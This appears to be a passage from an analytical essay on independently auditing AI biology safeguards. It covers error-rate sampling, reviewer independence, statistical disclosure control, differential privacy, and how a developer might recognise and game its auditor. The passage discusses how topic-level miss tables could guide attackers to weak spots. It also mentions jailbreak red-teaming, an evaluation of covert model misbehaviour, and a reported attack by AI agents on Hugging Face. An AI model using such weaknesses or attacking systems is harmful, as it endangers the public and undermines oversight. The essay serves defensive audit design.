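Even with both groups doing their work properly, the criteria reviewers would report that 79% of the blocks were correct, while the blind panel would report 5.7%.

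For example, suppose one rule blocks any question about growing a virus, and 40 of the 734 sessions came from students asking in general terms how manufacturers make flu vaccines. The criteria reviewers would mark all 40 blocks as correct, and the panel would mark all 40 questions as harmless. The developer would have to rewrite the rule to help these students, because retraining the classifier to follow its rules more closely would still block them and might block a few others who had previously got an answer.

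The same comparison is useful for underblocking. If the panel finds a dangerous answer among the allowed sessions, the criteria reviewers can check whether the rules forbade it. The classifier made a mistake if the rules did forbid it; otherwise, the rules have a gap that a test against the developer's own policy would not have found.

But a disagreement doesn't prove the developer wrong, because the 734 sessions lie in its safety margin, which may also stop some dangerous requests. The criteria reviewers could estimate the margin's effect by rerunning the sampled sessions through a classifier without one. Suppose they estimate that removing the margin would allow 7,000 more harmless sessions a month but also 60 more dangerous ones. Recall would fall from 90% to 80%, and the developer would allow about 117 more harmless sessions for each additional dangerous one. Reasonable people could look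 at these figures and disagree about whether to remove the margin.

Anthropic has already asked outside experts to comment on a draft of its biology rules, so it evidently trusts some outsiders with at least part of the rules. But nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that those experts sampled real decisions or published their assessments of the rules.

### UK AISI's access to OpenAI's safeguards

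The closest precedent is work by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In May 2025 it began attacking the biology safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), UK AISI's testers had access to non-public prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI's internal policy guidance on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. OpenAI also gave them model versions with some protections removed and switched off individual safeguards so they could test the others separately.

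This was more than a criteria reviewer would need, and OpenAI said it hoped such collaborations would be a model for the field. OpenAI would therefore find it hard to argue that no outsider can safely read its criteria, though sharing them with a government institute is easier to justify than with a private firm.

UK AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, not counting errors in ordinary traffic. It produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI fixed faults in its products, enforcement and classifiers. Some of the faults let harmful content pass without triggering moderation. By the end, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. OpenAI's account includes no miss rate. It also includes nothing about harmless questions, so readers can't tell whether the fixes caused more overblocking.

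The Next Web describes a review that came closer to sampling real use, though Anthropic's own staff carried it out. After discovering that its biological classifiers hadn't been running on contractor chats, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search them for harmful biology. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety tests. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. An outside reviewer could have repeated this work but wouldn't have found any overblocking, because no biological classifier was running.

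### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access. An evaluator with that access could easily carry out the sampling protocol if it were part of the job.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. The work includes testing model safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). It could therefore cover biology blocks, although the announcement mentions neither biology nor overblocking. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, so the $120,000 for labelling looks affordable. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report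 their findings.

Accenture's independence is open to question. Anthropic (2025) had announced in December a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. A firm that makes money by helping clients use Claude has a reason to avoid embarrassing Anthropic. The arrangement also seems to break the AI Evaluator Forum's condition about other significant business, which the forum published the same day Anthropic announced Accenture's new role.

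Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reported that the principles OpenAI published in September covered outside assessments of critical safeguards in deployed models. That seemed to make OpenAI's plans suitable for a biology audit too, but the four assessments it announced in November concern other risks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, METR will study misbehaviour during a large training run, Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. None of these descriptions mentions biology questions from the public.

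Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are still a useful guide to what a reviewer can negotiate. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

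OpenAI also decides in advance which staff Apollo may speak to freely. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people. This restriction would probably hinder a sampling audit less than an investigation of a company's culture, because the audit relies mainly on records. But the criteria reviewers would still need to ask the people who wrote a vague rule what they meant.

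### Audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act provides two further models. Article 37 requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and to give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't sell the company other services related to the audited matters in the year before or the year after the audit. The company later publishes the report but may remove confidential information.

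These audits cover the platforms' duty to report the accuracy of automated moderation. But the Act doesn't set a maximum error rate, so a platform could comply while making many mistakes. An AI law that copied Article 37 would need to require auditors to estimate the error rates themselves, or they might only confirm that the developer had published some.

Article 40 lets approved researchers request platform data to study risks to society. They apply through a national regulator, so the platform doesn't choose who investigates it. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and make their results freely available. A platform can object that access would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness, but it must then propose another way to provide the data. This arrangement would suit biology safeguards, since a developer could offer supervised access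 on its own premises instead of sending out a file of conversations.

The accounting firm EY did a narrower audit of the moderation metrics that Meta had published for the last quarter of 2021. EY concluded that Meta had stated the metrics fairly and that its internal controls were working effectively, and Meta released the findings in May 2022. Such an audit can confirm that a company calculated its figures properly, but it doesn't show whether the company was right to remove any particular post. A similar audit of Anthropic's 85% cut in biology fallbacks could have confirmed the percentage without showing how many of the remaining fallbacks were mistakes.

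None of these precedents appears to have produced a rate of overblocking for biology.

| Precedent | What outsiders could examine | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and OpenAI | Biology policy, safeguard prototypes and monitor reasoning | A summary by OpenAI, without error rates |
| Accenture and Anthropic | Models and safeguards, with employee-like access | The plan |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Selected models, data and staff, for questions about alignment | The terms, with reports to follow |
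| Article 37 audits | A platform's relevant data and premises | Audit reports, with confidential parts removed |
| Article 40 research | Platform data on risks to society | Researchers' findings |
| EY and Meta | Moderation metrics and the controls behind them | EY's conclusion about the metrics |

### Dependence and shared caution

A reviewer that depends on the developer may be reluctant to criticise it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves both the members of the assessment teams and the staff they meet. OpenAI says that it never makes payment contingent on results. This rules out the most direct financial pressure, but a reviewer who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient. A fixed term and an outside appointing body would help more than a promise not to tie payment to results.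 Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now but believes that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

A reviewer given confidential material can still publish criticism. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report arguing that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic supplied unpublished material, and METR still found in its original review that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR later released an updated review and explained how the two versions differed. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, so this example may be less informative about reviewers paid by developers.

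Even a financially independent reviewer may share the developer's outlook. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many evaluation organisations are closely tied to the AI industry and to charities that worry about catastrophic AI risk. In biology, a panel made up entirely of people who already think a large safety margin is sensible might approve blocks that most working biologists would consider ridiculous.

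People who share the developer's views will often reach the same decisions as the safeguard independently, so hiding its decisions from the panel doesn't solve this problem. A better remedy is to recruit vaccine researchers and clinicians as well as biosecurity specialists, and to publish each group's results separately. Biologists have interests too, since many would like fewer blocks. If the earlier split over 2,000 sessions were between these two groups, their rates would be 2.4% and 3.0%, and readers could see that the choice of panel made a small difference.

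### Finding reviewers and protecting what they read

Biologists who understand both laboratory work and weapons risks are scarce, and some of the best candidates work for the developer's customers or competitors. Sampling limits how many of them the audit needs. Fifteen experts wrote BioTIER's prompts, and a panel of 15 could do the 600 hours of labelling in 40 hours each. Graduate students could probably label the plainly educational sessions, which would leave the specialists more time for dual-use cases.

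An investigation that tries to read everything is harder to staff. According to Mother Jones, outside researchers who studied the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. People can read 6,000 sessions themselves, although a sample this small gives only a rough estimate of recall.

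A leak is a more serious risk. Each additional person who knows the criteria could disclose them by accident or on purpose, and a security breach at the reviewer could also expose them. Dividing the work between two groups limits this risk. Only two or three people read the rules, and the panel members know which questions they consider dangerous but not which ones the safeguard blocked, so they can't map its boundary. The panel members do see some harmful answers. If the sessions are divided evenly, each of the 15 members would read about 800, of which roughly eight would be dangerous. The developer could reduce this exposure further by sending those few to members who already have the relevant expertise.

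The privacy objection is harder to dismiss, because sampling only 2% of the month's biology sessions doesn't protect someone whose medical question is in the sample. The developer could ask users for permission first, but those who agreed might not be typical. Suppose professionals, who often have unpublished work to protect, agreed half as often as everyone else. The invented developer's measured false-positive rate would then be 2.1% instead of 3.0%. If the developer knew how many sessions came from professionals, the reviewer could correct for the difference by giving their sessions more weight. This would preserve users' right to refuse, but it assumes that the professionals who agreed had the same kinds of questions blocked as those who didn't.

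## Choosing how much detail to publish

A reviewer who samples real decisions can calculate many figures that the developer should not publish because they would help someone trying to find the safeguard's boundary. Before releasing a figure, the developer should ask what such a person could learn from it.

Someone trying to infer the criteria could learn almost nothing from the overall rate. The hypothetical developer wrongly blocks 9,000 of its 299,400 benign biology sessions, or 3.0%. One broad rule about protein design plus a thousand scattered mistakes could produce that figure, and so could hundreds of narrow rules. Rates by topic reveal more about the criteria, and changes in those rates reveal even more.

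### Subtracting one table from the next

Suppose the developer publishes its wrongful blocks by topic every month, and the number of benign sessions in each topic stays the same.

| Topic | Benign sessions | Wrongly blocked in March | Wrongly blocked in April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | 150,000 | 1,000 | 1,010 | +10 |
| Coursework | 100,000 | 1,200 | 1,190 | −10 |
| Genetics | 35,400 | 1,400 | 1,415 | +15 |
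| Protein design | 8,000 | 3,000 | 2,985 | −15 |
| Vaccines | 6,000 | 2,400 | 600 | −1,800 |
| Total | 299,400 | 9,000 | 7,200 | −1,800 |

A reader who saw only the totals would learn that the false-positive rate fell from 3.0% to 2.4%, which could be due to a better classifier, a higher threshold or a new rule. The topic rows show that the rate for vaccines fell from 40% to 10% while the rates for other topics barely changed. A better classifier or a higher threshold would probably have affected several topics at once, and chance would typically change the vaccine count by only about 50 sessions between months, if blocks are independent. The developer has therefore almost certainly loosened a rule about vaccines, even if it never announced the change.

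Statisticians call this differencing, and government statistical offices have worried about it for decades because it can expose individual people. sdcTools' *Frequency tables*, a chapter of a handbook on statistical disclosure control (publishing data without giving away secrets), gives an example of two tables of working hours, where the first band is "under 20 hours" in one and "under 25 hours" in the other. Subtracting one table from the other reveals that exactly one man in the area works between 20 and 24 hours a week. The UK's Government Analysis Function warns that successive monthly or quarterly releases carry a similar risk, because the change between them may be small.

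The two sets of figures can also come from the same month. Suppose the developer's March table lists 2,400 wrongful blocks in 6,000 vaccine sessions, and a blog post mentions that the safeguard wrongly blocked 1,260 of the 4,800 sessions that were not about manufacturing. Subtraction leaves 1,200 sessions about manufacturing, of which the safeguard wrongly blocked 1,140, or 95%. A rate that high suggests a rule to block manufacturing sessions, since a classifier that was only making mistakes would let more of them through.

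A person is most exposed in a table cell that counts few people, but this example shows that a rule can be exposed by a cell that counts many events, here 1,140 blocks. The nearest equivalent in official statistics is what sdcTools calls group attribute disclosure. If a table shows that every married person in an area works full time, anyone who knows that a neighbour is married also knows that she works full time, however many married people there are. Likewise, if a table shows that a safeguard blocks nearly every session on a subject, anyone can predict that the next one will probably be blocked.

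A developer can catch many of these problems by keeping a log of everything it has released, as the Government Analysis Function recommends, and checking each new table against it. The log should include blog posts, safety documents and figures given to journalists as well as the regular reports.

### What users can already find out

There is a good argument that the level of detail matters little, because users see the outcome of every question they ask and can find out for themselves that a safeguard blocks questions about vaccines. *fable5 classifier fpr* measured block rates for eight subjects with just 120 harmless questions. Someone who asked 30 harmless vaccine questions in March and another 30 in April would probably notice if the block rate fell from 40% to 10%.

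Developers also announce some changes, and subtracting one table of error rates from the next can't expose a change that is already public. They announce these changes because users can't benefit from a looser rule that they don't know about. With its August update, Anthropic told users to expect fewer fallbacks when they asked about symptoms or lab results. In September, it said that Fable 5.1 could now find software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them.

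The usual reply is that anyone can read a published table for free, whereas probing the safeguards costs money and risks a ban. The table also reflects the experience of thousands of people, including experts who ask questions an outsider might never think of.

Both sides seem to be right, but about different figures. Harmless questions are easy to ask and unlikely to get anyone banned, so a table of overblocking by topic saves an attacker little, perhaps a few dozen questions. To measure underblocking, however, an attacker has to ask for dangerous help repeatedly, which is the behaviour that account reviewers look for. A table of underblocking by topic would give the attacker those results without the risk of a ban.

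An attacker may also have little need for either table if another company's model will answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered nearly all of BioTIER's risky prompts, although Marshall and colleagues scored only whether a model answered, not whether its answer was accurate or useful. Keeping one developer's boundary secret helps most when its model is much more capable than the permissive alternatives, and helps less as those alternatives catch up.

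### Misses by topic

Suppose 50 of the invented developer's 600 dangerous sessions concern one topic. The safeguard misses 30 of those 50 and 30 of the other 550.

| | Dangerous sessions | Blocked | Missed | Recall | Blocks per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak topic | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40% | 0.7 |
| All other topics | 550 | 520 | 30 | 94.5% | 17 |
| Total | 600 | 540 | 60 | 90% | 9 |

Public reports should leave out a safeguard's misses by topic, because no other aggregate figure would save an attacker as much effort. If the safeguard is weak on one topic, a table of misses by topic would reveal it, while an overall recall of 90% would not. An attacker who didn't know about the weak topic might trigger many blocks before getting a dangerous answer, and each block is a chance for the developer to notice. An attacker who had seen the table might succeed on the first or second attempt.

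Marshall and colleagues found that one theme accounted for more than two-fifths of the risky prompts that the four strictest models wrongly answered. They reported the weakness but replaced the theme's name with a code "for safety", and did the same in a chart of how refusals of risky prompts changed between May and July. But they named the themes in their table of harmless prompts that models wrongly refused. This distinction seems right because biologists can see where the models are too strict, while developers know that a serious gap exists and can ask for the benchmark to find out where.

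OpenAI has also published counts of failures without identifying their subjects. Expert testers sent it 179 submissions while trying to break ChatGPT agent's biology safeguards. Of these, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and in 25 the model seemed too cautious. OpenAI said that before release it had either fixed each of the 16 or decided on review that the content was allowed. It left out the details of a different kind of attack, in which somebody hides instructions on a web page, to avoid giving future attackers a "roadmap".

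Because of this restraint, the public can't tell whether a weakness is trivial or alarming, and a developer facing no outside pressure might be slow to fix it. An auditor who sees the full table can reduce the problem by reporting how many weak topics there were and how many the developer has since fixed.

### Protections and their costs

The simplest protection is to use broader categories. If the invented developer merged genetics, protein design and vaccines into "research biology", the combined rate would fall from 13.8% in March to 10.1% in April. Readers would see a real improvement but not which rule had changed. The counts would still be accurate and add up. But in March a vaccine researcher would see 13.8% when the rate for her own subject was 40%, and in April she wouldn't know that it was worth trying again. The categories also have to stay the same from month to month, because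 moving a topic between them would let readers work out its figures by subtraction.

A minimum cell size hides any count below a set number. Official statisticians often use three, so that nobody in a cell of two can work out the other person's details. *10 is the safest number that there's ever been* explains how a research laboratory at the UK's Office for National Statistics chose a minimum of ten. A simple analysis with random data, which has since been lost, suggested that opportunities for differencing fall very quickly once the minimum rises above five or six.

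A minimum of ten would protect a patient with a rare disease who was one of three people blocked in some narrow category. It would not hide the vaccine rule, because the vaccine cell contains 2,400 blocks. Readers can also lose a surprising amount of information. If only one cell is missing, anyone can recover it from the total, so the publisher has to hide others too. In one of the Government Analysis Function's examples, protecting a small table of benefit claims meant hiding nine of its 12 inner cells.

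Rounding hides small changes in the counts, but rounding the vaccine counts to the nearest hundred would still leave them at 2,400 and 600. Ordinary rounding can also be easy to undo in part. Suppose a developer rounds to the nearest five and reports 10 blocks in one subtopic, 20 in another and 35 in total. The true total must be at least 33, but the two parts can't exceed 12 and 22. The first part is therefore 11 or 12, and the second is 21 or 22. sdcTools favors controlled rounding, which adjusts the figures together so that they still add up and readers can't narrow them down this way, though it is harder to carry out.

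Estimating error rates from a sample already hides some detail. If experts label 1,000 of the developer's 9,540 blocked sessions, their estimate of wrongful vaccine blocks is accurate only to within about 250. That margin would hide the effect of a rule affecting 100 sessions, but not one affecting 1,800. Monthly totals of all blocks by topic need no labels, so they can be exact and could reveal more about the rules than estimated error rates do.

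Delaying publication works when the safeguard changes in the meantime. Readers would learn little about Fable 5's current rules from a June 2026 topic table, since Anthropic rewrote them in August. But if a rule stays the same for a year, a six-month delay protects nothing, and biologists wait for figures they could have used. It would make more sense to release the details of a weakness once the developer has repaired it, though other companies may not have repaired theirs. The coded theme in BioTIER was a blind spot for nearly every model, so identifying it once one developer had fixed the problem could still send attackers to the other models.

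A developer can publish ranges instead of exact rates. With bands of 0–5%, 5–20%, 20–50% and over 50%, the vaccine rate would move from the third band to the second, which reveals the direction of the change but not its size. These bands would hide a fall from 45% to 25%, because both rates are in the same band, but would show a fall from 21% to 19%. Ranges seem more useful for recall, where a developer can promise a minimum such as "above 80%" without revealing every small drop. Readers should be able to tell whether a range was chosen for security or is a margin of error, because more sampling would narrow only a margin of error.

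The last option is a confidential annex that contains the full tables and goes only to an auditor or a regulator. It preserves all the detail, but the public has to trust whoever reads it. OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report is only a partial precedent, because the people who relied on it to approve the safeguards were inside OpenAI. The public report should at least list the tables in the annex, so that readers know what the developer measured even if they can't see the results.

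### Why differential privacy doesn't hide a rule

Differential privacy is poorly suited to keeping a safeguard's rules confidential. It mathematically limits what published statistics reveal about any individual record, but a rule affects thousands of records.

*Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) gives the standard definition. Let *M* be a method of publishing a statistic, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in at most one record. The method is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

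Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can affect the result, and smaller values give stronger protection. A second parameter, δ, is a small allowance for failure, set to zero in the method described here. With ε = 1, adding or removing one session can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7.

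The usual way to achieve this for a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The scale of the noise is the most that one record can change the count, divided by ε. One session changes a count of blocked sessions by at most one, so with ε = 1 the scale is 1. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 1.4, and the noise is between −3 and 3 about 95% of the time.

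The hypothetical developer might therefore publish 9,002 wrongful blocks instead of 9,000. Nobody could use the figure to tell whether a particular session was wrongly blocked. But the false-positive rate is still 3.01%, and the fall of 1,800 in April is just as obvious, because the noise in the difference between two months has a standard deviation of only 2.

*Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024) makes the same point about averages. Even if an organisation adds random noise to each record separately, the average of the noisy data approaches the true average as records accumulate, because the noise cancels out. *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing* (2023) also notes that differential privacy doesn't inherently protect summary statistics.

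The developer could try to protect the whole group of 1,800 sessions by making the noise 1,800 times larger, which would give it a standard deviation of about 2,550. The published vaccine count for April could then easily be negative, and an overall rate of 3.0% could appear as anything from 1.2% to 4.8%. This is why *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* describes group versions of differential privacy as useful only when the group is small relative to the dataset.

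That study uses a different framework, distribution privacy, which is designed to hide properties of the dataset as a whole. A developer could in principle use it to hide one property while publishing another, but the two are hard to separate here because the vaccine rule caused the entire fall in the overall rate. Hiding the rule's effect would mean publishing a less accurate overall rate.

Differential privacy can still protect users with little loss of accuracy in large counts. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes it as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to individuals in a dataset, and people who ask a chatbot about their illnesses deserve that protection. A developer must add up the privacy loss from everything it publishes, as *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) explains. If a user has one session in each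 month's count, twelve monthly reports at ε = 1 add up to ε = 12, which allows the probability of a given set of published counts to differ by a factor of more than 160,000 depending on whether that user's sessions are included. Keeping the yearly total at 1 would require adding noise with a standard deviation of about 17 to each monthly count. That would make no practical difference to a count of 9,000 but would make a count of three useless, so narrow categories are better merged or left out.

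### A specimen report

The hypothetical developer could fit its public report for March on one page. The figures come from its samples of 1,000 blocked and 5,000 allowed biology sessions, with separate results from 200 dangerous sessions that its staff planted as a test.

| Item | Published entry |
|---|---|
| Safeguard | One named version of the model, classifier and policy, 1–31 March |
| Traffic | 10,000,000 sessions, of which 300,000 concerned biology |
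| Blocks | 9,540 biology sessions with a refusal or fallback |
| Labels | Independent biologists, asked: "Is this answer safe to give to a stranger?" |
| Sample results | 57 of 1,000 blocks were correct; 1 of 5,000 allowed sessions should have been blocked |
| False-positive rate | 3.0% (margin of error 2.96–3.05%), or 2.4% if disputed sessions count as correct blocks |
| False discovery rate | 94.3% (93–96%), or 73.4% if disputed sessions count as correct blocks |
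| Recall | 90% (about 67–99%), for sessions recognised as biology |
| Recall on planted sessions | Above 80% (a range chosen for security) |
| Safety margin | About 7,000 of the wrongful blocks were intended |
| False-positive rate by subject | Health and coursework, about 1%; research biology, about 14% |
| False-positive rate by user | Professional biologists, about 30%; everyone else, about 1% |
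| Rule changes | None since February |
| Confidential annex | Blocks by topic, misses by topic, exact recall on planted sessions, repairs in progress |

The single miss in the sample is a very small count, but it has no topic attached and could have come from any of 290,460 allowed sessions. Hiding it would add very little privacy and would prevent readers from checking the recall estimate.

A second table, which the developer could publish once and leave unchanged, explains who sees everything else.

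| Information | Who sees it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rates and sample counts | Public | They average over every rule, so they reveal almost nothing about any one of them |
| Overblocking in two broad subject groups | Public | Researchers need to know how often the safeguard will interrupt them, and anyone can test this with harmless questions |
| Monthly overblocking by topic | Auditor | Successive tables would expose unannounced rule changes |
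| Misses by topic | Auditor | They would show an attacker where to start |
| Sampled conversations | Auditor's panel, on the developer's systems | They may contain medical details or unpublished research |
| Criteria and classifier threshold | The auditor's two or three criteria reviewers | They are needed to check intended blocks, and each extra reader adds to the risk of a leak |
| Text of dangerous answers | Panel members who label them; withheld from every written report, including the annex | An error rate needs only the label |
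| Names and account details | Withheld from the auditor and the public | The error rates don't depend on them |

The rate for research biology is probably the most debatable public entry. It would have dropped from about 14% to 10% in April, and an attentive reader would have guessed that the developer had loosened the safeguard. A more cautious developer could publish that rate once a quarter, though some biologists would then have to discover the improvement for themselves. The "Rule changes" entry for April could instead say that the safeguard now allows more questions about vaccines, without quoting the new rule.

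## Which published numbers an outsider can verify

A reader with no special access could test only a small part of the specimen report, by sending the model harmless questions and counting how many are blocked. The other figures depend on logs, expert labels or both. Nobody can confirm the recall figure exactly.

| Number | Evidence needed | Who holds it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block rate on a fixed set of benign questions | The questions and an account | Anyone | Real users may ask different things, and the system may treat the tester differently |
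| Share of one customer's sessions blocked | That customer's own records | The customer | Other customers may have a different experience |
| Share of all sessions blocked | The full log of decisions | The developer and any reviewer it admits | Some traffic may never have reached the log |
| False discovery rate | A random sample of blocked sessions, with labels | The same | Experts disagree about dual-use questions |
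| False-positive rate on live biology | The same, plus a sample of allowed sessions | The same | The topic classifier may have missed some biology |
| Recall on planted sessions | The list of planted sessions and their outcomes | Whoever planted them, and the developer | Real attackers may use other methods |
| Percentage fall in blocks | Both counts, from comparable traffic | The developer | Users may have changed what they ask |
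| Recall on real traffic | Every dangerous session, correctly labelled | Nobody | Only an estimate is possible |

According to IntuitionLabs, Anthropic's API answers a declined request with an ordinary successful response whose stop reason is "refusal". A drug company that builds on the API can therefore count its own blocks exactly, although software that looks only for error codes would count none. If 20 such companies pooled their counts, they could publish a block rate for professional users without the developer's help. The companies most annoyed by blocks would probably be the most eager to join, so the pooled rate might be too high.

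Recall is different because nobody, including the developer, has a complete record of the safeguard's misses. To find every miss among the invented developer's 290,460 allowed biology sessions, two experts would each have to read all of them, which would take about 29,000 hours in total at three minutes per session. They would still mislabel some sessions, and they would never see biology sessions filed under another subject. Any recall figure for live traffic is therefore an estimate, and readers have good reason to distrust one published without a range.

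### True figures that mislead

A developer can mislead readers without publishing anything false. Suppose nine in ten of the invented developer's blocks are fallbacks and the rest are refusals. The developer could then truthfully make any of the first five statements below about the same safeguard. The last statement is the kind of claim Anthropic made about Fable 5.

| True statement | What it leaves out | Check that exposes it |
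|---|---|---|
| "We wrongly blocked 0.09% of sessions." | The rate for benign biology is 3.0%; 97% of sessions were about something else | Ask for both counts, or send benign biology questions |
| "We refused 0.3% of biology sessions." | A weaker model answered another 2.9% | Record which model answers each test question |
| "Our false-positive rate fell from 3.0% to 1.1%." | Professionals moved to a trusted access programme | Ask for the rate across both groups together |
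| "We wrongly blocked 2.3% of benign biology sessions last week." | Exams had tripled the number of coursework questions | Fix the reporting period in advance and ask for the whole month |
| "Our false-positive rate is 0.68%." | The developer blocked another 7,000 harmless sessions on purpose | Ask for the number of intended blocks, or use independent labels |
| "We cut biology fallbacks by 85%." | The starting level | Ask for both counts, or repeat an old set of benign questions |

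The effects of these choices multiply when a developer combines them. If it leaves out the safety margin, counts only refusals and divides by all sessions, the count of wrong blocks falls from 9,000 to about 200 in 10,000,000 sessions, or 0.002%. The developer could disclose every step in a footnote and still report a rate 1,500 times lower than 3.0%.

When users have been moved to the programme, the combined rate shows whether anything improved. If the programme blocks 5% of the 20,000 professional sessions, the combined rate is 1.3% and the improvement is real. If it still blocks 30%, the combined rate is 3.0% and the developer has only moved the blocked sessions to another table. A sudden drop in sessions from verified accounts would be a warning that the professionals had left.

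Outsiders could check the 85% claim by repeating the launch-week exam test, in which Fable 5 blocked 43 questions. An 85% cut on questions like these would leave six or seven blocks. If 20 remained, the cut was evidently much larger for other kinds of question. A result of zero would be harder to interpret, because the new classifier may have been trained on the exam questions.

### When a system recognises its auditor

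All of the outsider's checks depend on the safeguard working the same way for testers as for other users. A developer could recognise an auditor by the account name, the payment details or a set of questions sent every month, and loosen the classifier's threshold for that account. This could happen without any intent to cheat. For example, a sales team might put a well-known evaluator on a list of trusted users to make the evaluator's experience more pleasant.

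Something similar reportedly happened with Meta's Ad Library, a search tool that lets regulators look for fraudulent advertisements. According to a Reuters report described in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026), Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators searched for, ran the same searches itself and deleted the scam advertisements that came up. The regulators then saw fewer scam advertisements than the public did.

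Research on manipulated audits mostly concerns fairness, such as whether a bank's model approves men and women at similar rates. Godinot and colleagues calculate that a dishonest company must change at least *g* × *n* answers to pass, where *g* is the amount by which the true gap between the groups exceeds the permitted gap, and *n* is the number of people in the smaller group in the audit. With 400 people split equally and an excess gap of one percentage point, the minimum is two answers.

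The same arithmetic applies to a block rate. In the earlier example, an auditor sent 300 professional biology questions and the safeguard blocked 90. To lower the measured rate from 30% to 10%, the developer would have to answer 60 of the blocked questions, which would add almost no risk because they are harmless.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that if an auditor can reach a system only through a single audit interface, no number of queries will reveal a manipulation that meets the required standard. The company knows the questions and the measure, so it can look for a set of answers that passes and return it if one exists. The auditor has nothing to compare those answers with, so the audit establishes only that the interface complies.

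The remedy is a second source. Volunteers could send the same 300 questions from ordinary paid accounts. If the safeguard blocks 90 of theirs and 30 of the auditor's, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Even a few duplicates help. If the developer changes *m* of *n* answers and the auditor has independent results for *k* questions chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one change is

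1 − (1 − *q* × *m* / *n*)ᵏ

where *q* is the probability that the developer fails to recognise a check question as one. With 60 changes in 300 answers, ten check questions and *q* = 0.8, the chance is 83%. With two changes in 400 answers and five check questions, it is only 2%. A single mismatch isn't proof either, because a safeguard can block a question once and answer it an hour later.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit questions among others. The company answers a large agreed set of questions and commits to its answers. The auditor then retrieves a random part of them through an encrypted lookup that doesn't reveal which part. By their formula, a company that wants a 95% chance of hiding the one-point gap should change 220 of 2,000 answers instead of two of 400, and five check questions would then catch it 37% of the time. But fewer than 220 changes might work. Changing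 only ten answers would bring the gap down to the limit, and the company could then pass about half the time if the limit is wide compared with the sampling error. The chance of catching it would fall back to 2%.

Hiding the questions is also less useful when testing a safeguard, because a developer can loosen the threshold for all 2,000 questions as easily as for one. Duplicate questions sent from ordinary accounts would provide most of the protection against this.

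As another defence, *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) has the auditor compare the answers with those of models it could reasonably expect. Anthropic says that Fable blocks dual-use virology, so auditors should be suspicious if an audit account never has a virology question blocked. The study also notes that a company can manipulate an audit more easily if it receives every question before it has to answer any. Auditors should therefore spread their questions over several weeks.

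Even honest answers leave doubt about how a safeguard would handle questions nobody asked. For example, a safeguard that answers 600 questions about school biology could still block every question about vaccines. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) measures this doubt as the range over which the audited property could vary among all models that would have given the same answers. Asking about more subjects narrows that range much faster than asking more questions about the same one.

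### Committing to the classifier and the log

When a figure depends on logs, the developer can use cryptography to show that it didn't change them afterwards. The basic tool is a commitment, a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different string, but the string doesn't reveal the file's contents.

Before the month starts, the developer publishes a cryptographic commitment, which is a short string computed from the classifier's weights, its threshold and the text of the policy. The computation should include a long random number, because otherwise someone could try every plausible threshold and see which one produced the published string. If the developer later shows a reviewer a more accurate classifier than the one it used, the string computed from that classifier won't match the published one.

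Each night, the developer also commits to that day's log by building a Merkle tree. It computes a string for every session record, combines the strings in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one string, the root, remains. With 10 million records in the tree, a reviewer needs 24 steps and less than one kilobyte of data to check that a given record was in the log. The developer can reveal 6,000 sampled sessions to the reviewer this way and keep the others sealed.

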